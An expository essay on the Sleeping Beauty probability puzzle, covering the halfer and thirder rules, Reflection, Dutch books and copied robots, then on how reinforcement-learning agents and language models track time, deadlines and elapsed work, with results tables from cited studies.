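In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern analyses the problem using a model that computer scientists developed for reasoning about what the parts of a computing system know. An agent's local state is the same as its agent state. A global state combines the local states of all the agents with the state of the environment, which in Beauty's case includes the day and the result of the toss.

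A run r is a function that gives a global state for each time 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a system is a set of runs. A point (r,m) is a run together with a time, and information sets here consist of points. A system is synchronous for an agent if

m = m' whenever its local state is the same at (r,m) and (r',m').

In a synchronous system, the agent always knows the time, because all the points it considers possible have the same time. Suppose Alice tosses two coins, and Bob learns the first result only after the second toss. If Bob's local state is empty both before and after the first toss, he can't tell those times apart, so the system is not synchronous. Halpern makes it synchronous by adding a "tick" to Bob's state after the first toss.

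For Beauty, Halpern uses a model with two runs, each with a probability of 1/2. It leaves out the time she spends asleep.

| Time | Heads run | Tails run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | before the experiment | before the experiment |
| 1 | awake | awake |
| 2 | after the experiment | awake |
| 3 | | after the experiment |

Her local state is "awake" at three points: time 1 in the heads run, and times 1 and 2 in the tails run. These points form one information set. It includes two different times, so the system is not synchronous.

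### Forgetting or not knowing the time

Halpern attributes the difficulty to asynchrony, meaning that Beauty doesn't know the time, whereas most earlier writers attributed it to her forgetting. He points out that the same two runs also describe an agent who forgets nothing. She knows that someone has tossed a coin. After heads, one round passes before she hears that the experiment is over, and after tails, two rounds pass. She doesn't notice time passing, so her local state is the same at all three points. Because the model is the same, the probability she should give to heads during this period should be worked out in the same way as Beauty's.

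Beauty has perfect recall under Halpern's definition, which requires that an agent's local state always determine the sequence of different local states it has been through, ignoring immediate repetitions. At all three points when she is awake, that sequence is "before, awake". Piccione and Rubinstein's definition is stricter, and under it Beauty is absent-minded if she has a decision to make each time she wakes.

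Two rival answers arise only if some of the runs an agent considers possible pass through her information set more often than others. Forgetting alone is not enough. Suppose an agent with a clock sees a coin land heads at time 1 and has forgotten the result by time 2. Her probability of heads falls from 1 to 1/2. Conditioning on evidence can't produce that drop, but nobody disputes the 1/2. Asynchrony alone is not enough either, as one of Halpern's results shows.

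### Two ways to do without a clock

In a synchronous system, updating is simple. Each run has at most one point in the agent's information set, so we give that point the probability of its run and rescale the total to 1. Halpern describes two ways of extending this to runs with several points in the same set:

- The halfer rule, which Halpern developed with Mark Tuttle, gives each run that passes through the set its ordinary probability, rescaled to exclude the other runs. The points on a run share its probability. Halpern and Tuttle leave the shares undefined because the problem does not determine them, but they can be equal.
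- The thirder rule, which generalises Elga's answer, gives every point the full probability of its run and then rescales.

If the coin lands heads with probability β, the halfer rule gives heads probability β when Beauty wakes. Under the thirder rule, the one heads point has weight β and the two tails points have weight 1-β each, so heads has probability β/(2-β). For a fair coin, the two rules give 1/2 and 1/3. The same rules gave the halfer and frequency-weighted beliefs about which exit the absent-minded driver is at.

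The halfer and thirder rules can give very different probabilities. Suppose heads has a probability of 0.99 and leads to one waking, while tails has a probability of 0.01 and leads to 9,900 wakings. The halfer rule leaves the probability of tails at 0.01. Under the thirder rule, the heads waking has a weight of 0.99 and the tails wakings have a total weight of 0.01 × 9,900 = 99, so the probability of tails is 99/99.99, or about 0.99. A Beauty who follows the thirder rule therefore switches from being almost sure of heads to being almost sure of tails when she wakes, although she always knew that she would wake.

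This seems absurd if we count experiments but sensible if we count wakings. In 10,000 repetitions there are about 9,900 heads wakings and 990,000 tails wakings. Someone who says "tails" every time is right at 99% of the wakings but wrong in 99% of the experiments. Halpern observes that "half the trials" and "half the time" mean the same thing in a synchronous system, so we are not used to choosing between them.

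Halpern also objects to the first step of Elga's argument. Under the halfer rule with equal shares, the probability of heads given that it is Monday is 2/3. But if the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday, she has a new local state, which occurs once in each run, and the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. So we can agree with Elga that Beauty should think heads and tails equally likely after learning that it is Monday, without agreeing that "heads, Monday" and "tails, Monday" are equally likely before that.

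Winkler replies that in Elga's argument Beauty knows in advance that she will learn the day. If it is Monday, she is certain to find out, so it is hard to see why the two probabilities should differ. The halfer rule still makes them differ, which is a drawback of double halfing.

### Learning the day from a lamp

An agent without a clock can work out the time from anything that is more likely at one time than another. Suppose that each day the researchers randomly set a lamp by Beauty's bed to green or red, with a 1/4 chance of green on Monday and a 3/4 chance on Tuesday. Beauty wakes and sees a green lamp.

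Under the thirder rule, we multiply the probability of each coin result by the probability of green on that day:

- heads, Monday: 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8
- tails, Monday: 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8
- tails, Tuesday: 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8

Dividing by the total of 5/8 gives 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. So the green lamp raises the probability of Tuesday from 1/3 to 3/5 and lowers the probability of heads from 1/3 to 1/5.

The halfer rule instead uses the probability that each run contains a green waking. Heads and a green lamp on Monday have a joint probability of 1/8. After tails, Beauty sees green at least once unless the lamp is red on both days, which has a probability of 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. Tails with at least one green waking therefore has a probability of 1/2 × 13/16 = 13/32. Given a green waking, the probability of heads is (1/8)/(1/8 + 13/32) = 4/17, or about 0.24. When the lamp is green on both days, the two wakings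 split the run's probability equally. The total probability of Tuesday is then 21/34, or about 0.62.

Lewis's version has different results again, because Beauty starts from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and conditions on the colour in the ordinary way.

| | Green: heads | Green: Tuesday | Red: heads | Red: Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder rule | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Halfer rule | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
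| Lewis | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

If the lamp were always red on Monday and always green on Tuesday, Beauty could tell the day from its color. The halfer and thirder rules would then give the same answers. If she saw green, she would know the coin had landed tails, and if she saw red, the probability of heads would be 1/2.

Oddly, the halfer rule's answer also changes with details that have no connection to the day. Suppose the lamp has N colours, all equally likely on both days. A tails run gives Beauty two chances to see any particular colour, so the rule gives heads a probability of N/(3N-1). This is 1/2 for one colour, 2/5 for two and about 0.334 for a hundred.

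A clock that Beauty can't interpret has the same effect. Winkler imagines a display that counts the days since the asteroid impact at Chicxulub. Beauty reads an eleven-digit number and can't tell which day of the week it is. For any number she sees, there are three possibilities: heads and this was Monday's number, tails and this was Monday's number, or tails and Monday's number was one lower. If she had no idea what number to expect, the three possibilities belong to three equally likely runs. Each run contains her present local state only once, so both rules give heads 1/3. Winkler notes that in some frameworks, including Halpern's, any device that measures time can change the answer.

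So the halfer rule gives 1/2 only if Beauty's wakings are exact duplicates. The problem defines them that way, but a real person would notice a different noise or ache each time. Lewis's version avoids this difficulty because ordinary conditioning on an irrelevant colour leaves the probability of heads at 1/2.

### Reflection

Under the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, someone who is certain she will give an event probability x tomorrow should give it probability x now. More generally, her present probability should lie between the lowest and highest she might have later. Halpern treats Leonard Savage's Sure-Thing Principle as essentially a special case, in which an event that will have probability α whatever she learns should have probability α now.

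A thirder violates both principles. On Sunday she assigns heads a probability of 1/2, but she knows that on Monday she will assign it 1/3, however the coin lands. Elga takes this to be a counterexample to Reflection. Monton (2002) finds a way to defend Reflection using van Fraassen's treatment of forgetting, but sees a problem with that treatment and also concludes that she should assign heads 1/3 on Monday.

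Winkler argues that such violations are ordinary and don't require memory loss. Suppose a man wakes early on a winter morning without a clock. He thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the schools are closing for snow, in which case a siren will sound at 7:00. By 6:59 he has been lying there for a while, and if he ignored the siren, he would think it as likely as not that 7:00 had passed. Since he hasn't heard it, three possibilities remain, all about equally likely: it is before 7:00 and the schools are closing, it is before 7:00 and they aren't, or it is after 7:00 and they aren't. His probability of closure is therefore about 1/3. He could have predicted that it would be lower at 6:59, but this gives him no reason to lower it in advance, because he won't know when it is 6:59. If he considers a moment he can recognise, such as when it gets light enough to see his dresser, the average of his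 possible estimates is still 1/2. Like the man at 6:59, Beauty can't tell when it is Monday.

Halpern counts Reflection in favour of the halfer rule. He proves that in any system with perfect recall, synchronous or not, an agent who follows this rule conditions its probabilities for runs on which runs are still possible, and satisfies the general form of Reflection. Waking up rules out neither of Beauty's two runs, so her probability of heads stays at 1/2.

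Even then, Reflection works less neatly without a shared clock. In an example Halpern takes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, a prisoner has two clocks. Clock A starts at 6:00 and clock B at 7:00, and each is equally likely to be right. The lights go out at midnight if a fair coin lands heads and stay on if it lands tails. At 11:30, the lights are still on. If A is right, the clocks then read 11:30 and 12:30, so the prisoner can exclude only the case where B is right and the coin landed heads, and he gives heads a probability of 1/3. If B is right, the clocks read 10:30 and 11:30, so he can exclude nothing and gives heads a probability of 1/2.

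His original 1/2 lies within this range, so the general form holds. But 1/2 is a weighted average of 1/3 and 1/2 only if 1/3 gets no weight, although the two cases are equally likely. According to Halpern, the weights are probabilities of getting certain evidence only in a synchronous system. To check this, he changes the example so that the prisoner knows A is right and is uncertain about which clock the jailer uses. The prisoner then expects the lights to be on at 11:30 with probability 3/4, in which case he will give heads probability 1/3, and off with probability 1/4, in which case he will be certain of heads. The weighted average is (3/4)(1/3) + (1/4)(1) = 1/2, which matches his original probability.

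### Two coins

*A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) shows that the halfer rule can also violate Reflection. In its example, researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, whatever the results. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday. The coins look the same, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. If she sees heads, how likely is it that the two coins match?

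When Beauty sees heads, her probability that the coins match should be 1/2, since one fair coin provides no information about whether the other matches it. The halfer rule gives 1/3, because it excludes only the run in which both coins landed tails, and the coins match in only one of the three equally likely runs that remain. It also gives 1/3 if she sees tails. So under this rule Beauty gives a match 1/2 on Sunday, although she knows that she will give it 1/3 at every waking. If the researchers then tell her the day, her probability returns to 1/2, and she can foresee this while she is awake and losing no memories. The thirder rule gives 1/2 throughout, because two of the four possible wakings in which she sees heads are in the run where both coins landed heads.

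This is consistent with Halpern's theorem, which requires perfect recall. Beauty lacks it when the coins differ, because by Tuesday she has forgotten that she saw the other result. But this weakens his claim that forgetting is not the real issue. The disagreement between 1/2 and 1/3 can arise without forgetting, but the halfer rule can lose its main advantage if Beauty forgets anything that differs between her wakings.

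A halfer can get 1/2 in Conitzer's example by treating the present waking as a random draw from all the wakings in its run. The chance of drawing a heads waking is 1 if both coins landed heads, and 1/2 in each of the two cases where they differ, so the probability of a match is 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2. But suppose the researchers let Beauty sleep through days when the coin landed tails. The chance of drawing a heads waking is then 1 in all three cases, and the same method gives 1/3. By this method, what she should believe on seeing heads depends on whether the researchers would have woken her to show her tails, even though she could easily tell that waking from a heads waking. Conitzer thinks any way of extending the halfer position will have some unintuitive consequence like this.

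Lewis's halfer has a simpler problem. On Sunday she pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 if the coin lands on tails. On Monday, after learning the day, she gives heads a probability of 2/3 and pays $20 for a ticket that pays $30 on heads. She has spent $35 and will get $30 back however the coin lands.

### What bets can establish

Suppose someone offers Beauty $1 at each waking for correctly naming the result of the coin toss. Always saying "tails" earns $1 on average, because she is paid twice when she is right, and always saying "heads" earns 50 cents. But if the $1 is split between the two wakings when the coin lands tails, both answers earn 50 cents on average. Halpern concludes that each way of paying supports one of the rules, and that the problem doesn't determine which to use.

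The same goes for Dutch books, sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. Halpern describes one by Christopher Hitchcock against halfers. On Sunday Beauty pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails, and at each waking she pays $10 for a ticket that pays $20 on heads. A halfer who considers each bet separately thinks both are fair. After heads she loses $15 and gains $10, and after tails she gains $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 either way. Halpern then constructs a Dutch book against thirders. On Sunday Beauty pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on heads, and at each waking she pays $20 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails, but the second bet counts only once per experiment. A thirder thinks both are fair and also loses $5 either way.

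Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that the thirder is safe from Dutch books once we represent the problem correctly. This claim is easiest to defend for bets that pay separately at each waking. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, describes a bet whose payoff can depend on both wakings together. At each waking Beauty may say "deal". After heads, this costs her $9. After tails, she gets $6 in total if she says it both times, and otherwise nothing. A thirder who follows causal decision theory will say "deal" if she is at least 75% confident that she would also say it at the other waking. If she says it at every waking, and also took a bet on Sunday that pays $8 on heads and costs $7 on tails, she loses $1 however the coin lands.

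Winkler reports that Conitzer, who studied whether rational choice can settle such beliefs, distrusts arguments like this one, in which the value of a decision depends on what Beauty does at another waking. Conitzer considers only additive games, where Beauty's total payoff is the sum of separate amounts for each waking, and shows that thirders play these games optimally.

A bet that Winkler uses shows why. At each waking, Beauty may accept a bet that costs $3 if the coin landed heads and pays $2 if it landed tails. Accepting every time is worth (1/2)(-3) + (1/2)(4) = $0.50 per experiment. A thirder values one bet at (1/3)(-3) + (2/3)(2) = $1/3, which is the $0.50 divided by 1.5, the average number of wakings. In any additive game, a thirder's valuation is the true average divided by the average number of wakings, so she ranks her options correctly. A halfer who counts only the present bet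 values it at -$0.50 and wrongly refuses.

Conitzer does not think this settles which degree of belief is right. As with the driver's bets and psy-kosh's charity problem, the second waking has to count exactly once, and a halfer can count it in the payoff instead of in the probability. So additive games show only which probability to use with the payoff from a single waking.

### Present evidence and earlier beliefs

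Schwarz argues that both sides are partly right. The evidence Beauty has when she wakes supports heads to degree 1/3. If we start by treating the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday as equally likely, her being awake rules out "heads, Tuesday" and leaves three, only one of which has heads. But Schwarz denies that she should simply match her beliefs to her present evidence. She also had beliefs on Sunday, and the question is how best to update them when she may be about to lose information.

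He compares updates by how accurate Beauty can expect her new beliefs to be, judged from Sunday. If only Monday's beliefs counted, she should wake up certain that it is Monday and give heads 1/2. After tails, however, she would have the same certainty on Tuesday and be badly wrong, so both wakings should count. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by the squared error and let x be the probability she gives to heads. There are two ways to count the tails wakings:

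- If we average their errors, the expected error is (1/2)(1-x)^2 + (1/2)x^2, which is smallest at x = 1/2.
- If we add them up, it is (1/2)(1-x)^2 + x^2, which is smallest at x = 1/3.

Schwarz prefers the average because of cases in which people are copied. Suppose a machine scans a sleeping man, destroys his body and rebuilds it on one moon if a coin lands heads, or on two moons if tails. If we add up the errors, he should assign a probability of 2/3 to tails when he wakes. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, people constantly split into copies. By the same reasoning, someone unsure whether this happens should grow ever more confident that it does, without any relevant evidence. Averaging avoids this and leads to Lewis's position, including the probability of 2/3 for heads after Beauty learns that it is Monday.

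The choice between averaging and adding is much the same as Halpern's choice between trials and times, so the accuracy argument is only as strong as these judgements about copying. A thirder who thinks the man on the moon should believe tails has no reason to accept that argument. Schwarz's distinction still helps locate the disagreement, because most arguments for 1/3 use only the evidence Beauty has when she wakes, while the usual argument for 1/2 starts from what she believed on Sunday.

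### Robots that are copied

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy considers a population of robots that learn from experience, in a world that can copy them. Suppose a robot in state 0 moves to state 1 at the next step, and a robot in state 1 becomes two robots, one in state 0 and one in state 1. Both remember everything the original did. If we start with one robot in state 0, the robots have these memories:

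| Step | Histories the robots remember |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0-1 |
| 2 | 0-1-0, 0-1-1 |
| 3 | 0-1-0-1, 0-1-1-0, 0-1-1-1 |

At step 2, half the robots remember moving from state 1 to state 0 on their second move. At step 3, only a third do, because only the robot in state 1 was copied again. So no single probability for that move is right for a randomly chosen robot at both steps. In this example the share settles at about 0.38, so robots could learn a stable hypothesis about how their world works.

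Kosoy shows that this can fail once the robots choose actions. In one example, action a doubles every robot in state 0, action b doubles every robot in state 1, and action c sends each robot to either state with equal probability. If the robots alternate between c and a, two thirds of them remember that the latest c led to state 0. If they alternate between c and b, only a third do. The apparent effect of c therefore depends on what the robots do afterwards. An ordinary learning agent cannot represent this, because it assumes its observations depend only on what has already happened.

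Kosoy's remedy uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent considers a set of possible environments and chooses the policy with the best worst case. An imaginary adversary picks a time n and predicts the robots' policy up to then. The model simulates the whole population under that policy, picks one robot at random at time n, and lets its history unfold. If the robot departs from the predicted policy, it gets the highest possible reward, so false predictions can't make a policy look worse. Kosoy expected the average robot to learn this model and, if patient enough, to do almost as well as possible, but had not checked the claim about performance.

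Kosoy thinks the same should hold for any fixed way of weighting the robots, so an agent could learn without first deciding how to count copies. If that is right, the halfer's and thirder's ways of counting are two frames of reference, and an agent can be rational in both. This would help a robot choose its actions, but Beauty still would not know which probability to give when the researchers ask.

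The robots in this simple model never lose memories. To allow for memory loss, Kosoy defines a robot's policy as a function of its current memory contents, so the robot can act without assuming that its memory accurately records the past.

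## Trained agents that must keep time

Sleeping Beauty can reason about what day it is because she knows the rules of the experiment, but most artificial agents start without such knowledge. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers in a neural network until the agent earns more reward, so how the agent handles time depends on that training and on its inputs. Designers sometimes supply the time as an input. If they don't, the agent may learn to track time itself. A language model has to work out the time from the text it receives.

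### Working backwards from a deadline

When a task ends at a fixed time, the best action in a given place can depend on how many steps are left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-state task. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after T steps.

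Backward induction solves such a task by starting from the end. With n steps left, jumping earns 1 and then loses n-1, for a total of 2-n. Staying is worth whatever the agent can get with n-1 steps left.

| Steps left | Jump now | Stay | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | jump |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | stay |
| 3 | -1 | 1 | stay |
| 4 | -2 | 1 | stay |

So the agent should stay until the last step and then jump. If it can't tell how many steps are left, state A looks the same at every step. Always staying is worth 0 and always jumping is worth 2-T. Pardo and colleagues conclude that staying put is the best such an agent can do for any T above 1. This is true when T is 3 or more, but with T = 2 the task is the A-then-B problem again, where tossing a fair coin at each step earns 1/4.

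The time left can also determine how much risk is worth taking. In another of their tasks, a car is stuck in a slow queue nine slots from its exit and earns a reward of 1 only if it gets there in time. Waiting in the queue moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 probability of causing a crash, which ends the episode.

With one slot to go and one step left, the car should overtake, because 0.8 is better than 0.5. With two steps left, it should wait. It then gets out at once with probability 0.5 and can otherwise overtake at the last step, so its chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking straight away gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The same calculation, continued backwards, gives these best actions and chances of success:

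| Steps left | One slot from the exit | Two slots from the exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | overtake, 0.80 | too late |
| 2 | wait, 0.90 | overtake, 0.64 |
| 3 | wait, 0.95 | overtake, 0.78 |
| 4 | wait, 0.98 | wait, 0.87 |

Overtaking is better when a car's chance if it stays in its present slot is less than three quarters of its chance one slot further on.

### Agents that see the time left

Control theorists had long known that policies for tasks with a deadline need the time as an input, and Harada showed this for reinforcement learning in 1997. But according to Pardo and colleagues, reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked it, even in their standard benchmarks. Pardo's team therefore trained agents with and without the remaining time as an extra input.

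In the queue of cars, the agents that saw the remaining time learned to adjust how much risk they took based on it. The agents that did not see it learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each slot, and the mixture depended on the random numbers used in training.

Hiding the time can spoil learning even when the best policy doesn't need a clock. Pardo and colleagues show this on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and the episode ends after three steps. The agent should walk to the closer goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stay where it is. It could follow this policy without counting steps, since its starting cell determines whether it should set out.

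Their Q-learning agent based its estimate of each cell's value on its estimate for the next one. Without knowing the time, it couldn't distinguish a cell reached with two steps left from the same cell reached with none, so it averaged the two cases. As a result, it overvalued cells that were too far from a goal to reach it in time. By their formula, heading for the larger goal from four moves away looks worth about 12, although the agent runs out of time before reaching it and loses 3. This agent always set out for the closest goal, while one with a separate table of estimates for each step learned the right policy.

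They also compared the two kinds of agent on 19 simulated control tasks, in which jointed bodies have to walk, hop or reach for things. All but one had a limit of 1,000 steps. Seeing the remaining time significantly improved performance on several tasks. On some, the agents that could not see it did as well at first but then stopped improving. This happened because, as they got better, they survived until the time limit more often, and similar-looking states then had very different returns. When future rewards counted as much as present ones, training often collapsed for the agents that could not see the time.

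The hopper is a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With 300 steps per episode, an agent that could see the time learned to throw the hopper forward just before the end. An agent that could not see the time and was trained without discounting learned to stay in place and collect the small bonus for not falling.

Agents that aren't told the time often still do fairly well, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The time limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, or heavy discounting may make it unimportant. The observations may also contain a clue to the time, such as the distance covered so far.

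### Time limits that belong only to training

A hopper that falls over at step 300 is not useful if we want it to keep going. Designers may still want to split training into short episodes, because frequent restarts give the agent more varied experience. The time limit is then not part of the task, and Pardo and colleagues think the agent should not learn to expect it.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, all steps look alike, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The true value is 10. If training stops every 10 steps and the algorithm treats each stop as the end of all reward, one update in ten leaves out future reward. The estimate v then settles at about 5.3, the solution to v = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9v.

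Their remedy is to add the estimated value of the last state whenever a time limit, rather than the task, ends an episode. The algorithm then learns as if the run had continued. A hopper trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another test, an agent learned to push a cube to a series of targets from episodes of 50 steps. Over 1,000 steps, it reached far more targets than an agent trained in the usual way.

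The remedy also helps algorithms that learn from stored experience. As an agent's behaviour changes, it reaches the time limit in different states, so old records of where episodes ended become misleading. On a grid task where a large store of experience had badly slowed learning, the size of the store made almost no difference once the remedy was applied.

### Agents that build a clock

An agent that must measure an interval without a clock among its inputs has to find something that changes regularly. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) adapted a task that neuroscientists use with people and monkeys. The agent looks at a screen and acts by moving its gaze. A red "Ready" cue flashes, and after a delay a yellow "Set" cue flashes. The agent must then wait for the same length of time before looking at a green target. It earns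 a reward if the time it waits is close enough to the original delay. The delays ranged from 10 to 100 frames, or about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds.

One kind of agent had a recurrent network, whose internal values carry over from each frame to the next. It learned the task almost perfectly and also handled delays that were not in its training, including some outside the training range. Deverett and colleagues summarised the activity of its 128 memory units in a single number. This number acted like a counter, rising steadily after "Ready", falling after "Set", and returning to its starting value when as much time had passed since "Set" as between "Ready" and "Set".

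Another kind of agent had a feedforward network, which keeps no information from one frame to the next. Deverett and colleagues were somewhat surprised that it learned the task too, though more slowly and less accurately. It tended to make short intervals too long and long ones too short, and did worse with new delays.

The agent kept time by moving its gaze. After "Ready", its gaze followed a fixed path, and when "Set" flashed it switched to a different path that led to the target. As a simplified example, suppose the gaze moves one dot to the right in every frame until "Set" flashes, then moves up a row and goes one dot to the left in every frame. If the delay lasted n frames, the gaze also takes n frames to return to its starting column. The rule "right on the lower row, left on the upper row" needs no memory, because the current image shows where the agent is looking.

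The agent therefore meets the condition for a well-defined policy by making its observations differ from frame to frame. Deverett and colleagues call this autostigmergy, after stigmergy, in which animals coordinate by leaving traces in their surroundings. The agent's gaze serves the same purpose as the robot vacuum's notebook. In an experiment that Deverett and colleagues cite, rats that had to time an interval similarly developed a fixed routine of movements that filled it.

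Two variations help to separate having a clock from learning to use one. When Deverett and colleagues left the recurrent network's weights random and untrained, the agent learned the task as well as before. A likely reason is that even a random recurrent network changes state over time, so the trained layers only have to learn which action goes with which state. When they cut the experience used for each policy update from 100 steps to 10, the recurrent agent coped, but the feedforward agent, which has to learn a long chain of movements rewarded only at the end, did much worse.

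Later researchers have used similar tasks to test particular kinds of memory. *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (2024) includes one version in which the agent must reproduce an interval to within 20% and another in which it must pick the longer of two intervals. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025), agents watch a video and mark off intervals of two to five steps. Some watch a blank video, so they cannot tell the time from the picture. *Chronocooked* (2026) is a benchmark devoted to interval timing in trained agents.

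### The date in a language model's text

A language model's weights don't change during a conversation. Its agent state is the text in its context, which includes its instructions, the messages so far and the results of any tools it has used. The model receives the same input whether a user sends a given reply after three minutes or three days, unless something in the text indicates the time.

When the text gives no date, a model relies on what it learned in training. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the year, and also gave them openings such as "In 1960 there" to see whether a past-tense verb was the more likely continuation. The first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely is the year the model's grammar implies. In 13 models without further training to follow instructions, this year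 was on average 10 months from the end of the training data. After such training, the year models gave when asked was also within a year of the end of their data.

Putting the year in a model's instructions changed the year it stated much more than the verb tenses it used. van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small model with the year in its instructions and tested it on 351 different years. It stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year 1.7% of the time. When the instructions gave the year as 2005, it answered "2005" but still preferred the past tense for 2015. Among Gemma and Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, the best one always stated the right year, but its tenses matched in 53.3% of cases. So the date can be part of the agent state without affecting everything that should depend on it.

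### Noticing that time has passed

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a share price and then asks again later. After three seconds the assistant can repeat its answer, but after three hours it should look up the price again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, wrote 1,864 conversations of this kind, each in three versions that differ only in the length of the last pause. People judged whether the assistant should answer directly or call a tool, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement.

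Without timestamps, the three versions are identical, so a model that always gives its most probable reply must give the same reply to all three. The best of 18 models scored just over 55%, where guessing would score 50%. Adding a timestamp to every message made a correct policy possible, but no model exceeded 65%. Most models called tools more often with timestamps, whether or not people thought they should.

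The models mostly didn't take the time into account. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces from Qwen models contained a timestamp. Stating the length of the pause outright improved the scores by at most 4 percentage points, so difficulty with subtraction doesn't explain the low scores. A general reminder to pay attention to the time had almost no effect, and detailed rules with examples helped mainly the more advanced reasoning models. Further training on some of the scenarios led to large gains on the others, at least in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

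More recent agents often look up the time themselves. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tests five models that resume a conversation after a break and can call a clock. When the user didn't mention the date, the four models with visible reasoning called the clock in 157 of 168 replies. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, called it in 1 of 42, and even when it had the date, it recognised only 1 of 14 past events as past. These conversations concern events with definite dates, which may make the need for a clock more obvious than a share price does. *ChronoState* (2026) describes a system that gives the model the elapsed time as a hidden number instead of adding it to the visible text.

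Text can also be evidence of time without any timestamps, since a long reply usually takes longer to write than a short one. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked six models which of two replies had taken longer to generate. From the text alone, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time. Wang and colleagues then added timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time. The two reasoning models followed the timestamps and were right in at least 98% of cases, but the two smallest models kept relying on length and fell below 50%. As with Beauty's lamp, the value of length as a clue depends on how it relates to the time.

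### Negotiating against the clock

A language model can also face a deadline. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when it was told only the total time at the start, and in 32% when every message also included the time left. It reached a deal in at least 98% when the limit was on turns instead of time, so it was able to negotiate.

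The agents without a countdown did have most of the information they needed. Each message used up time at a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, and the instructions explained this rule. An average message of 93 words therefore took about 37 seconds, and an agent could have estimated the time left from the length of the conversation. In a later round, Sehgal and colleagues told the agents to do this. These are the percentages of negotiations that ended in a deal:

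| Model | Total time given once | Told to track the time | Time left shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

GPT-5.1 did better when it tracked the time itself than when it was shown the countdown, while tracking the time did not help GPT-5-mini. In a separate test, a repeated message to "act with urgency", which gave no information about time, helped GPT-5.1 even more than the countdown did. So part of its problem was failing to settle more readily in response to a known deadline. Backward induction builds in this response because it gives an action for each amount of time left.

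### How long an agent has been working

Language models are especially poor at judging how long their own work takes, because that depends on hardware and network delays that the text doesn't show. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate this for 68 tasks. Before starting, GPT-5 typically overestimated, giving about six times the true duration, and GPT-4o gave nearly four times. Estimates made afterwards were also unreliable. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for longer tasks with tools that had taken 10 minutes.

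Newer agents estimate elapsed time much better when they can consult a clock or the times recorded in their logs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how long they had taken over 23 finished tasks. With all the evidence available, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. Without the timestamps, other time cues and the record of its reasoning, the factor rose to 5.38. For GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, it rose to about 2.6. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short question-answering tasks.

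They also asked the agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours, on 222 tasks. Each task had three requested times, the longest typically 16 times the shortest.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical error factor | Increase in running time for a 16-fold request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

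All three models could check the time, so access to a clock doesn't explain the differences. The software around the models doesn't either, since Astra kept its large lead over Fable when the two swapped software. Fable ran over when asked to work for a short time and stopped early when asked to work for a long time, which looks like the feedforward agent's bias towards middling intervals. But Ofengenden and Andriushchenko explain it more simply, saying that Fable mostly works for as long as the task needs, however long it was asked to work.

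An agent can also keep to the requested time without working throughout it. Of 49 punctual Astra runs on tasks involving tools, 11 were still making progress near the end, 24 were rechecking earlier work, and 14 had apparently finished and then slept until the time was up. More work may often have gained little, since Astra scored higher with the longest requested time than with the shortest on only 23% of tasks.
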